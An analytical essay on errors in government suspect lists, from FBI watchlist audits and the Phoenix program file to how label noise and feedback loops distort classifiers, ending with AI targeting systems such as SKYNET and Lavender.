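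The audit does not support that. An identity is not a person, and even 35% of the roughly 400,000 people then on the list would be 140,000. More importantly, a missing case code is often just a missing case code. When the auditors pulled the files for 261 of these identities at the three field offices, they turned out to belong to 101 people:

- For 39 people, the FBI was still investigating or gave another justification for the listing.
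- For 59 people, it had closed the case or could give no justification, and it took them off.
- The other three were a transferred case already dealt with, a faulty data import, and a person whom the National Counterterrorism Center wanted to keep on the list.

At headquarters, a further check of 39 records found 31 with a closed case or no explanation, and 8 that needed only a corrected code. If the field office proportion held for all 24,000 identities, about 20% of the FBI's entries should have come off the list, or about 28% if the headquarters proportion held. Both samples are small, so the true figure could lie outside that range.

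The 20% and 28% figures don't measure innocence either. Many of the outdated entries were for people whom the FBI had listed properly under its rules but should have removed when it closed their cases. Whether a case is open or closed doesn't prove whether the person is harmless, and an innocent person under active investigation would have passed the test. The share of innocent people could therefore be higher or lower than 35%, and it can't be determined from the audit.

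For the 59 people the FBI removed, the delay averaged 1,112 days, or about three years. Two of them were dead. Screening officers had encountered ten of the others 49 times while the FBI had no reason to keep them listed.

The 68,669 identities also did not include what may have been the weakest records. From 2002 the FBI's fingerprint division passed on the names of about 50,000 people whom the American military had detained, mainly in Afghanistan and Iraq. The division saw its role as passing on names and left the judgement to the military. The National Counterterrorism Center worried that the nominations arrived with little information and that nobody was clearly responsible for them. The division had no process for removing them. Captors in Afghanistan had sold prisoners for bounties, so these records particularly needed review. Members of the FBI's hostage rescue team, who took fingerprints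 on missions abroad, didn't know that their work was putting people on the watchlist.

### Names wrongly left off

The 15% of investigations with a missing nomination involved 35 people. Some agents did not know that the rule covered domestic terrorism, and one forgot the paperwork. In at least three cases, someone with the suspect's name entered the United States while the suspect was missing from the list. While other nominations were late, nine more people with matching names tried to cross the border at least ten times. These were matches on names, so some of the travellers may not have been the suspects.

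A list can therefore be too long and have gaps at the same time, and one overworked unit may cause both problems. Removing old entries may make the list more complete, since each outdated record takes up time that staff could spend on a new one.

The Inspector General's next audit, in 2014, found no terrorism suspects whom the FBI had failed to nominate for the watchlist, Courthouse News reported. But removal was still slow. For people not under investigation, the FBI typically took 44 business days to add a name and about 78 days to remove one, because of "redundant and inefficient processes" at headquarters.

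### Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security

In November 2004 an FBI agent in California, Kevin Kelley, filled in a nomination form for Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. The form's instructions were to tick the databases she should not be added to. He read them the other way round and unintentionally put her on the No Fly List.

On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport with her teenage daughter to fly home for a conference. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She flew out the next day, after officials told her that her name was off the No Fly List. At the end of January the State Department revoked her student visa, and when she tried to return in March the airline would not let her board.

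She used the complaint process first. About a year later, after she had already sued, the government wrote to her that it had corrected her records if a correction was warranted. It did not tell her whether she had been on a list.

The government fought her case for eight years. The district court dismissed much of the case twice, and an appeals court revived it both times. Meanwhile, officials removed her from the watchlist in 2006, put her back in March 2007, removed her again that May and relisted her in October 2009 under an exception to the reasonable suspicion standard. Kelley learned of his mistake in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. At the trial that December, the government conceded that she was not a threat to national security. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, could not board her flight to the trial.

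In January 2014 Judge William Alsup ordered the government to trace the error through its databases and correct each one. He compared bad information in the system to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Ibrahim still did not get her visa. Her lawyers claimed more than $3.5 million in fees, and the two sides were still disputing them in 2019.

A better system for grading sources would not have prevented the original mistake, because no informer was involved. Each later office received a complete and properly signed form. A one-line message asking Kelley to confirm the request to stop this person from flying would probably have caught the mistake, and would have taken almost no effort. The later relistings are harder to explain because much of the reasoning remains secret.

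### Complaints and other lawsuits

Other lawsuits have changed the complaint process more than the list itself. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the complaint system for the No Fly List was unconstitutional because the government did not tell people who complained whether they were listed or why. That October the government informed seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they were not on the list. In 2015 it began telling Americans who had been barred from flying whether they were on the list and, where possible, why.

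GAO counted only nine Americans and permanent residents who asked for reasons between December 2021 and September 2023. The government moved one of them to a lower tier, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person went on to the final stage, an appeal to the head of the Transportation Security Administration, and stayed on the list.

The government has also tried to end a case by taking the person who sued off the list. Yonas Fikre, an American, alleged that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informer at his mosque. The government removed him in 2016 and argued that there was nothing left to decide. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had promised only not to relist him based on the information it then had. If Fikre's account is true, the list was also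 used to recruit sources, and people who inform so that they can fly again have a strong incentive to name someone even if they have little evidence.

Court challenges to the wider watchlist have been less successful than challenges to the No Fly List. A federal judge in Virginia ruled in 2019 that the watchlist's process violated the rights of 23 American Muslims. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2021, holding in effect that delays and searches at the border were not serious enough to require more protection. People on the lower tiers, who greatly outnumber those on the No Fly List, therefore have little prospect of a hearing.

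### The oversight board's report

The oversight board published its report on the watchlist on 23 January 2025. It counted about 6,000 Americans on the list and, as Just Security reported, confirmed that the government prioritizes collecting new terrorism intelligence over checking whether its older records are still accurate. The board wanted the Threat Screening Center to follow set methods for periodic reviews and to check more actively whether the evidence against listed Americans was reliable.

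Agencies had begun to add "substantive mitigating information" to records, and the board recommended that they test whether this made the list more accurate. The board could not publish details, but such information presumably suggests that a person is harmless, so leaving it out biases the file towards guilt. For example, two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, multiply the odds that someone is a terrorist by 25. If the agency also has information that is ten times as likely for an innocent person as for a terrorist, the odds should be multiplied by only 2.5. A reviewer who sees only the accusations can't make that correction.

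The board also proposed that Americans who complain after repeated airport searches be told whether they are on the Selectee List, the tier that triggers those searches. It said the government should consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the secret evidence. Just Security called the proposals useful but said they would not change the low standard for nominations.

A few days later President Trump removed the board's Democratic members. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (April 2026) reported that one member, a Republican, remained. GAO's review covered procedure in more detail than the board's and made 24 recommendations to seven agencies. One was for the National Counterterrorism Center to review its own nominations of Americans every year, and several others were to set deadlines on complaints. The agencies that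 responded agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, but by August 2025 they had carried out only one.

Members of Congress introduced a bill on the accuracy of watchlist data that same month. It will lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027 unless it passes first. As of late 2026, the list has many new entries from the campaign against the cartels, its outside reviewer is much weaker, and no new law requires agencies to remove old names.

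### Arrests and bombings from old files

On 9 August 1971 the British Army began arresting suspected members of the IRA in Northern Ireland for internment without trial. Soldiers worked from lists of about 450 names, which drew heavily on police files, and arrested 342 people. Many of the files dated from an IRA campaign that had ended in 1962. They included retired men and at least one who was dead, and omitted much of the new generation doing the fighting. In some houses soldiers took the father instead of the son because the two had the same name.

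Within two days, the authorities released more than 100 of the 342 people arrested. The error rate may have been higher or lower than the 30% released, because some of those released may have been active IRA men and some of those kept in custody had done nothing. But releasing so many people so quickly shows that the officers soon lost confidence in many of the names. About 30 people died in the conflict that year before the arrests, and about 140 died in the rest of the year. Most historians think internment helped the IRA to recruit, though it was not the only cause of the rise in deaths.

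On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, partly because of old records. According to the American account, the CIA had meant to hit a military procurement office a few hundred metres away. An officer had the office's street address and estimated its position from the house numbers on nearby parallel streets, a method far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

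Other officials then checked the target against databases of embassies, hospitals and similar sites. The Chinese embassy had moved to a new building in 1996, but the databases still had the old address, so the officials found no problem with the target. Nobody asked the American diplomats who had been to the new embassy. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the right one and telephoned colleagues, but his warnings didn't stop the attack. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

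Several databases gave the same result because none of them had the new address, so a second and third search added almost nothing to the first. The same problem arises when three informers repeat one rumour.

A strike in 2026 appears to have had a similar cause. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American press reports, Pentagon investigators found that American intelligence had classed the site as military years earlier. Satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded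 it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database.

The investigators also blamed heavy reliance on the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Some staff at the military command expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Each side apparently thought checking was the other's job, as the FBI's fingerprint division and the military had with the detainees' names.

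This account comes from officials who described an unreleased review to reporters, so it is not yet an official finding. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that commanders had still not ordered the usual intelligence review, and *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to publish the findings. By late September the government had not publicly accepted responsibility. If the account is right, somebody had corrected the record seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

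### Which corrections worked

Sample audits have the best record of correcting errors on the American watchlist. The share of investigations with a missing nomination fell from 15% in the 2009 audit to none in the 2014 audit, though other changes at the FBI may have contributed. The FBI also removed 59 people from the list because auditors had asked about them. A random sample of about 400 entries is enough to estimate the share that is out of date to within five percentage points, whether the list has 10,000 names or a million. These audits can find entries that should have been removed when a case closed, but they don't detect entries based on an informer's lies.

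Complaints led to more removals, 88 in under two years, and the government did not have to search for the cases. But the 268 listed people who complained are equivalent to only about 4% of the 6,000 Americans on the list, and foreigners, who make up nearly all of the list, rarely learn anything about their status. The process also covers only travel problems, so people who are refused a job or a security clearance have to complain elsewhere.

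Lawsuits are far too slow and expensive to clear a list of errors, but they did reveal facts that no other method had. Every internal review of Ibrahim's record missed Kelley's mistake, which was discovered only when a lawyer showed Kelley the form. For a measure as harsh as a ban on flying, there is a strong case for giving everyone that kind of check early, perhaps before a judge in private, and not just people whose lawyers will work unpaid for years.

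The effectiveness of outside review depends on what evidence the reviewers can see and whether they have the power to act on it. The Guantánamo task force re-examined the underlying evidence with the President's authority, and officials released men as a result. The oversight board could make recommendations but could not remove anyone from the watchlist. It also had to leave out facts that the agencies wanted kept secret, and it lost most of its members within days of reporting. Orders from above can also fail if nobody checks that they are followed, as when Attorney General Biddle banned the FBI's danger classifications and Hoover responded by renaming the cards.

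Expiry dates are the obvious remedy for outdated entries, but the least tested of the remedies listed here. In the worked example at the start, deleting every entry after five years would hold precision at 82%. But after 20 years, about 47,000 people who still met the criteria would have been dropped unless an officer renewed their entries. The safeguard then depends on careful renewal, and a busy officer can renew a thousand names without reading them. California's gang database had a five-year limit, but in 2016 state auditors found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were later than that, many of them over a century away.

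A better rule would make an entry lapse unless the nominating agency records what it has learned since the last review, and would send a random sample of renewals to someone outside the agency. Officers would then have to do some work to keep a name, rather than to remove it as they do now. With annual reviews, this rule would have removed most of the 59 people in the 2009 audit about two years sooner, since the FBI had closed those cases or could not explain why the names were there.

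## Training a classifier on old list records

An old list can affect people its compilers never heard of if somebody uses it to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into categories. Each example has a label, the recorded answer, such as "member" or "not a member". Training adjusts the program so that its answers fit the labels as closely as possible, including any errors in them, known as label noise.

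The surviving computer file from the Phoenix program is a useful example. Training a targeting classifier on it is a thought experiment here, but political scientists have analysed the file statistically, and a classifier could easily repeat their worst mistake.

### How officials compiled the Phoenix file

In January 1969 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began a project to combine the records of Phoenix's local offices in one national system. Clerks in the district and province offices used coding guidelines to turn dossiers and neutralization reports into standard entries. The entries went to the program's directorate and then to the national police's data centre, where staff punched them onto cards and loaded them onto magnetic tape. The surviving file covers July 1970 to December 1972.

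The file's 73,712 records come from two worksheets. Clerks used one for suspects still at large, which accounts for 25,638 records. Douglass calls these a growing "wish list", because analysts digitized only some of the much larger number of people with dossiers or on blacklists. Clerks used the other worksheet after a suspect had died, been captured or defected, which accounts for the remaining 48,074. Only about 1,700 people on the wish list, or 6.6%, later had an outcome added, and Douglass suspects that some of those are coding errors. The file therefore rarely shows the same person both as a suspect at large and after death, capture or defection.

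A little over half of the people neutralized had not been on any blacklist. Defectors account for much of this, since about 70% of them were previously unknown. Most of those killed or captured had been on a list.

Nearly half of the file's cells are empty. Some gaps are easy to explain, since a suspect at large has no prison sentence to record. Others depend on what happened to the suspect. For example, age is sometimes missing for people whom soldiers killed in the field and never questioned. The codebooks don't explain how to treat missing values. The National Archives' *National Police Infrastructure Analysis Subsystem (NPIASS) I & II* (2006), a guide to the file's lookup tables, warns that few or no materials explain what some of the data mean.

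Most of the labels rest on statements by informers or suspects. Officers had to record how they had identified each neutralized person as a member of the Viet Cong infrastructure. The source was an informer in 33% of cases and the suspect's own confession in another 23%. Training a classifier on these records would mean treating those statements as facts.

### The "confirmed" field

Kalyvas and Kocher's *How Free Is Free Riding in Civil Wars* (2007) asked whether staying out of a rebellion is safer than joining it, as many theories assumed. The Phoenix file offered a rare way to check because it seemed to record both the strength of the evidence against each suspect and what happened to him. Kalyvas and Kocher compared suspects marked "confirmed" with the rest, starting from January 1971, when they believed the program had begun to rate its evidence this way.

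| Outcome | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 366 (4.5%) | 10,341 (20.3%) |
| Captured | 109 (1.3%) | 16,392 (32.2%) |
| Defected | 17 (0.2%) | 7,801 (15.3%) |
| At large | 7,587 (93.9%) | 16,355 (32.1%) |
| Total | 8,079 | 50,889 |

Unconfirmed suspects appeared to be more than four times as likely to have been killed as confirmed ones, and about 24 times as likely to have been captured. Kalyvas and Kocher's explanation was that confirmation had correctly picked out real Viet Cong agents, who had an organisation to hide them, while innocent people were easy to find. Using a small mathematical model based on that assumption, they estimated that Phoenix had killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every real agent. Writing for general readers in *Fog of War*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2016) concluded that the American campaign "systematically victimized those likely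 to be innocent".

They found that the result held for party members and non-members, at each level of the organisation, and month by month. They also considered whether confirmation took time, so that only people who stayed free long enough could be confirmed. They thought this unlikely, partly because captured suspects were confirmed even less often than dead ones, although officers kept collecting information about prisoners.

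That was a reasonable argument, but the clerks had never recorded a rating for most of the dead and captured suspects. The "Confirmed" field was on the wish-list worksheet, and the file conversion had entered "No" for all 48,074 people on the other worksheet. Douglass noticed because the other dossier fields were mostly blank for the same people. He thanks Kalyvas and Kocher for comments on his paper, and neither appears to have published a reply.

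Combining the two papers' counts shows how much of the gap came from the conversion. If every confirmed suspect was on the wish list, as Douglass's account implies, then 492 of the 8,079 confirmed suspects were later neutralized, or about 6%. That leaves at most about 1,190 neutralized people among the roughly 17,500 unconfirmed people on the wish list, or about 7%. The original comparison put these rates at 6% and 68%. The difference between 6% and 7% is too small to mean anything, given how many of the added outcomes may be coding errors.

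Even on the wish list, "No" may not mean that somebody judged the evidence weak. Kalyvas and Kocher report that the program had a current address for nearly 64% of confirmed suspects and for less than 1% of unconfirmed ones. Even if all of those few addresses belonged to people on the wish list, less than 3% of the unconfirmed people there had one. Officers may have known very little about these suspects, or clerks may have left that whole part of the worksheet blank.

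The correction removes the estimate of 38 innocent victims for every agent, but it doesn't show that Phoenix usually caught the right people.

### What a classifier would have learned

Suppose an agency treats neutralization as proof of membership and trains a classifier to predict it. On the converted file, the "confirmed" field would be one of the most useful inputs, because 68% of the "No" records end in neutralization and only 6% of the "Yes" records do. The classifier would therefore learn to lower a person's score when three independent sources had named him.

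If the agency instead used "confirmed" as the label, hoping to learn what real members look like, the classifier would mainly learn to recognise the wish-list worksheet. A record with an address, a photograph or an arrest order would get a high score because clerks filled in those fields on that worksheet. A program can easily detect which form was used. Douglass gave an algorithm only the pattern of empty cells, and it recovered the split between the two kinds of record.

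The blacklist field is worse, because none of the 25,588 suspects whom no list had mentioned is at large. A person on no list could enter the file only after being neutralized. A classifier would learn to predict death, capture or defection for every unlisted person, a group that included nearly everyone in South Vietnam.

An analyst who knew about the two worksheets could avoid these errors by separating the records, restoring the blanks and dropping every field that officers filled in after the event. But the file would still have no examples of people who weren't members. The people listed as at large are still suspects, and the file has no entries for people whom officers investigated and cleared. The agency would have to get its non-members from elsewhere, perhaps a census, and the classifier would then learn how suspects differ from the general population. More than 75% of the people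 in the file were men and more than 70% were of military age, so young men would get high scores whether or not they had done anything.

The file's internal consistency does little to protect a classifier from errors in the records. Douglass found that suspects with similar jobs in the Viet Cong had similar personal details and had met similar fates. He remarked that if the data were faked or wrong, the people responsible had been consistent about it. This consistency is some evidence that the records describe a real organisation. But officers who share assumptions about what a tax collector or a courier looks like will also produce consistent records, and a classifier will learn those assumptions from them.

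### When label errors can be corrected

Some errors do surprisingly little harm. Let *x* stand for everything the classifier can see about a person, *a* for the share of members whom the list misses and *b* for the share of non-members whom it wrongly includes. A person can be on the list in two ways, as a member it caught or as a non-member it wrongly included. Adding the two chances gives

P(listed | *x*) = (1 − *a*) P(member | *x*) + *b* (1 − P(member | *x*)),

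which simplifies to

P(listed | *x*) = (1 − *a* − *b*) P(member | *x*) + *b*.

A classifier trained on the list estimates the left-hand side. If *a* and *b* are the same for everyone and add up to less than 1, a person who is more likely to be a member is also more likely to be listed, so the classifier puts people in the right order. Only the scale is wrong, and an agency that knows *a* and *b* can correct it:

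P(member | *x*) = (P(listed | *x*) − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

If the list misses 40% of members and wrongly includes 2% of non-members, a person with a 50% chance of being a member has a 31% chance of being listed. The agency should then read a score of 31% as a 50% chance of membership. If the errors are purely random, so that the two error rates are equal, a cut-off of 50% needs no adjustment, because a person with a 50% chance of being a member also has a 50% chance of being listed.

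A classifier can therefore be more accurate than the list it learned from. Take again a population of a million with 1,000 members, and a list that includes 90% of members and 1% of everyone else. Only 8% of the people on the list are members. Suppose half of the members own a radio transmitter, but only one non-member in 1,000 does. Since the list's errors are unrelated to transmitter ownership, 31% of owners are on the list, compared with 1% of other people, and the classifier gives owners much higher scores. About 33% of owners are members, so a new list of owners would be four times as accurate as the old one, though it would miss half of the members.

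This depends on the errors being unrelated to the classifier's inputs, which grudges make unlikely. Suppose that one villager in ten is involved in a land dispute, and that 2% of villagers are members, both among those with a dispute and among those without. The list misses 40% of members in both groups. Neighbours falsely accuse 10% of the non-members who have a dispute and 1% of those who don't.

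| | No land dispute | Land dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 2% | 2% |
| Listed | 2.2% | 11% |
| Estimate after correcting with the average error rates | 0.5% | 16% |

A classifier trained on this list would rate villagers with a land dispute five times as dangerous as the rest, though the two groups are equally dangerous. The standard correction uses the village-wide average of *b*, 1.9%, and widens the gap from 5 times to more than 30. The corrected figures still average 2%, so an agency that checked only that average would find nothing wrong.

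In principle, the agency could use a separate *a* and *b* for each kind of person. It would have to know which features attract false accusations, and then establish independently which people of each kind were really members. An agency able to do that much investigation for many kinds of people might not need the classifier. The agency would get far too low a *b* for adults if it used the share of small children on the list, even though small children certainly aren't members. Adults can be falsely accused for reasons that don't apply to small children, such as to win a land dispute.

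Quotas cause a different problem by making *b* change over time. In the earlier example of a district that had to arrest 20 people a month, the number of non-members arrested rose from none in the first month to 14 in the twelfth. Officers who need names quickly will pick people who are easy to find, and a classifier trained on the arrests would learn to identify those people. Phoenix also had monthly goals, so its file may have the same problem.

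The correction also works best when labeling errors are independent from person to person, but list errors often come in batches. If a defector invents 52 names from one district, the training data contains 52 false examples that support each other, and the classifier may learn to treat the whole district as suspect. Dawid and Skene's method estimates each informer's error rate from how often the others agree with him, which doesn't help if they all share the same prejudice.

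Where *a* and *b* add up to more than 1, being listed is evidence that a person is innocent. This could happen in a village that insurgents control. If 30% of villagers are members, fear keeps 95% of members off the list, and villagers falsely accuse 10% of everyone else, then only 18% of listed villagers are members, compared with 31% of unlisted villagers. A classifier trained there would rank people in the wrong order. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), which covers errors that depend on the person as well as errors that depend only on the class, rules out this case by assuming that the two rates add up to less than 1 for every *x*. That assumption is sensible for doctors reading scans, who may find some scans harder than others but seldom have a reason to get the answer backwards.

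### How well current methods cope

In the 2010s, researchers developed several ways to train on faulty labels. One was to estimate the error rates and correct for them, as in the formula above. Another was to give less weight to examples that were hard to fit. In a method called co-teaching, two programs train side by side. Each selects examples that seem correctly labelled, and the other trains on them.

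These methods help, but much less when label errors depend on the example. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) gives results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with such errors added. The table compares ordinary training with generalised cross-entropy, an older method that gives less weight to hard-to-fit examples.

| Share of labels made wrong | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with generalised cross-entropy |
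|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 87% |
| 40% | 58% | 80% |
| 60% | 37% | 53% |

The gain was much smaller on a set with 100 categories and human labelling errors, where accuracy rose from 49.7% to 51.6%. Another older method, symmetric cross-entropy, did slightly worse than ordinary training on that set, and also on the 100-category photographs when 40% or 60% of the labels had artificial errors.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten methods on a fairly balanced set of medical images. Most coped reasonably well when 20% of the labels had errors that depended on the image. At 50%, the methods that estimate error rates began to fail, while co-teaching and methods that treat doubtful examples as unlabelled did better. At 90%, every method collapsed. Some classifiers got worse as training continued because they began to memorise the wrong labels.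 A researcher with a trustworthy set of labels can see when this starts and stop the training, but an agency with only its own list would see the classifier's score against that list keep rising.

These percentages are shares of all labels, not of the names on a list. In the population of a million, the list wrongly includes 9,990 people and misses 100, so about 1% of all labels are wrong. That would be very little noise in a benchmark, but because members are rare, 92% of the names on the list are mistakes. An agency with this list could still truthfully report that 99% of its labels are correct.

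Mislabelled photographs are also easier to detect than false accusations. A cat labelled "dog" looks unlike most of the dogs, so a program that discards examples that are hard to fit will often catch it. But a man who wants to be rid of a rival will describe him as the police expect a guerrilla to look, so the false record will fit the pattern well and the program will keep it. The program may instead discard the record of an elderly clerk who really was a member but resembled none of the others on the list.

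### Testing a classifier on the list it learned from

Developers normally test a classifier by holding back part of the data during training and comparing the classifier's predictions with the labels in that part. If the labels have the same errors throughout the data, the classifier scores higher by repeating them.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 800 secret members and the police list has 1,000 names. Of those, 600 are members, so 40% of the entries are wrong. The table compares three classifiers.

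| Classifier | Agreement with the list | Share of its names on the list | Share of its names that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the list exactly | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Names all 800 members and nobody else | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| Names nobody | 90% | – | – |

The first classifier gets a perfect score even though its precision is only 60%. The second is never wrong, but it loses points for every innocent person it leaves out and every member it identifies whom the police had missed. A developer who used this test to choose between them would pick the worse one, then tune it to follow the list even more closely.

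In practice a classifier can't reproduce the list exactly for people it hasn't seen, but it can learn the habits of the officers and informers who made the list, and those habits are the same in the records the developer held back for testing. Kalyvas and Kocher's analysis illustrates how little ordinary checks can reveal. They had tens of thousands of records, so their estimates had very narrow margins of error, and their result held when they divided the records by party membership and rank. Holding back a random half of the file would have confirmed the result again, because both halves had been through the same conversion.

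A developer can test a classifier somewhat better by splitting the data by district or by informer instead of at random, so that no district, or no informer, appears in both the training set and the test set. A classifier that has only learned one informer's enemies, or one district's way of filling in forms, will then do badly on the test set, but this test won't detect a prejudice that every district shares.

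The only direct test of the classifier is to take a random sample of the people it names and find out, from evidence independent of the list, whether they are members. Checking 200 names is enough to distinguish a precision of 60% from one of 75%. Estimating how many members the classifier misses is much harder. If 200 of the 9,000 people off the list are members, a random sample of 200 from those 9,000 will include only about four members. A confession after arrest is poor evidence for either estimate, since the list may have led to the arrest.

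### When predictions decide where officers look

A classifier in use also affects the records the agency will use to train the next version. If the agency sends officers to a district because of the classifier's output, they will bring back more reports from that district, and those reports will become new labels.

A hypothetical agency has 100 officers covering two districts, A and B, which have equal numbers of members. Each officer brings in five names a year wherever he works. By chance, 60 officers start in A and 40 in B, so A supplies 300 names and B supplies 200. If the agency assigns officers each year in proportion to the previous year's names, the split stays at 60 to 40 indefinitely. More data will never correct it, because each year's records show the same difference.

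If the agency concentrates on whichever district looks worse, the difference grows. In the table, the agency assigns officers in proportion to the square of the number of names each district had the year before.

| Year | Officers in A | Names from A | Names from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | 200 |
| 2 | 69 | 346 | 154 |
| 3 | 84 | 418 | 82 |
| 4 | 96 | 481 | 19 |

By the fourth year the agency has almost stopped looking in B, which still has as many members as A. Testing the forecasts against the new records would show no error, because each year the agency predicts what share of names will come from A, sends that share of its officers there, and gets that share of names.

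A related feedback loop operated during the Vietnam War, through bombing rather than informers. The Americans used a computer to score the security of South Vietnamese hamlets, and those just below a cut-off were more likely to be bombed than those just above it. The bombing led more people to take part in Viet Cong activities, which lowered the next quarter's score and made further bombing more likely. During a pilot in 1969, when officials calculated the scores but didn't circulate them, a low score had no such effect. The scores were partly right about the danger because acting on them had helped to create it.

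The simplest safeguard is to record how much effort went into each search. In the example, every officer brings in five names in both districts, so dividing names by officers would show that districts A and B are alike. An agency can also send some officers to randomly chosen places, which gives it a sample that earlier predictions haven't shaped. Neither measure shows whether the names are right, and both fail if informers hear where the agency is looking and bring it the names it seems to want.

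The Phoenix file has some of the information needed to account for how hard officers searched in each district. For most neutralizations, it shows whether the local Phoenix office directed the operation, supplied information for it or had no part in it. These offices directed or supplied information for about two thirds of the neutralizations, so a district with a busy office would probably have more records than an equally dangerous district with an idle one. But the file includes only operations that ended with a suspect killed, captured or defecting. Without records of the searches that found nobody, an analyst can't tell whether a district had more members or its officers looked harder.

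## AI systems that select people for lists

Some agencies have already trained a program on known suspects and used it to search the rest of a population for more. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried this around 2012 with mobile phone data from Pakistan, and Israeli intelligence officers have said their army did it in Gaza in 2023. More recent systems in Israel and the United States use language models to read intercepted calls, public tips and police records. Their owners have published almost nothing about how often these systems are wrong.

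### SKYNET

The NSA was looking for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Its presentation *SKYNET*, dated June 2012, describes a search through about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. The search used records of where each phone had been and how its owner used it, not what anyone said. A second set of slides, also called *SKYNET* and published by The Intercept, lists some habits that interested the analysts, such as taking only incoming calls, frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off.

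The training examples were seven phones belonging to known couriers. For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier, which does little harm because couriers are so rare. To test the program, they hid one courier's phone at a time, trained the program on the others and checked how high the hidden phone scored. With only seven examples, a single phone crossing the cut-off changed the share of couriers missed by 14 percentage points.

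A simple method, which measured how similar each phone was to the average courier's, wrongly flagged at least 20% of non-couriers' phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, did far better. The table gives its results at the cut-off where it missed half of the couriers. "Tasked" phones are ones the NSA already had under surveillance.

| Training examples | Other phones wrongly flagged | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
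|---|---|---|---|
| None (picking at random) | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Seven couriers' phones | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| The seven, plus phones mentioned in NSA reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

At an error rate of 0.008%, the program would wrongly flag 4,400 of 55 million phones. If Pakistan had 200 such couriers and the program found half of them, about 2% of the phones it flagged would belong to couriers. With only the seven original examples, it would have wrongly flagged 99,000 phones, and about 0.1% of the flagged phones would have belonged to couriers.

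The analysts also looked at the top of the ranking, which is a more sensible way to use such a program, and found 21 tasked phones in the top 500. Chance would produce fewer than one, so this is good evidence that travel and phone habits carry some information. But the test measures how well the program's ranking matches the NSA's existing choices. It can't show whether the other 479 phones belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travel for work.

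The extra training examples also have problems. Analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report might belong to someone other than the courier, such as a cousin. Travel was also one of the program's inputs, so choosing examples by travel partly determined which patterns the program would learn to pick out. If the analysts left these numbers in the ranking, some of the phones the program found were ones it had been trained on.

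One measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse with the extra examples, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. It is an average in which a phone ranked first scores 1, a phone ranked second scores 1/2, and so on. The program would score 1/14 if it ranked one of the seven phones second and the other six far from the top.

One of the highest-scoring phones apparently belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who traveled to meet militants for his job. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A reporter and a courier may well travel to the same places and be equally careful with their phones.

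Nothing in the slides connects SKYNET to drone strikes. The Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a well-known article that made the connection, partly because a former head of the NSA and CIA had said "we kill people based on metadata". That remark is evidence that phone records contributed to strikes, but not that SKYNET's rankings did.

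### Lavender

Before October 2023, the Israeli army would bomb militants in their homes only if they were senior, and officers built the case against each one separately. After the Hamas attack of 7 October, the army extended this policy to every member of Hamas's military wing, according to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024). It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed tens of thousands of new names. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine how the army got those names.

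By their account, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

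About two weeks into the war, officers checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were right. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that for junior suspects he only checked that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds. That check might catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but it could not catch one he had given to his brother. B. described errors of that kind as common.

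The main problem with the 90% figure is that it is unclear what the officers counted as right. The sample size matters less, because even 300 names would put the true figure within three or four points of 90%. The officers checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples included civil defence workers. If the officers used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct identification. They may also have checked the names against the same files the program used, in which case they would have missed any errors in those files.

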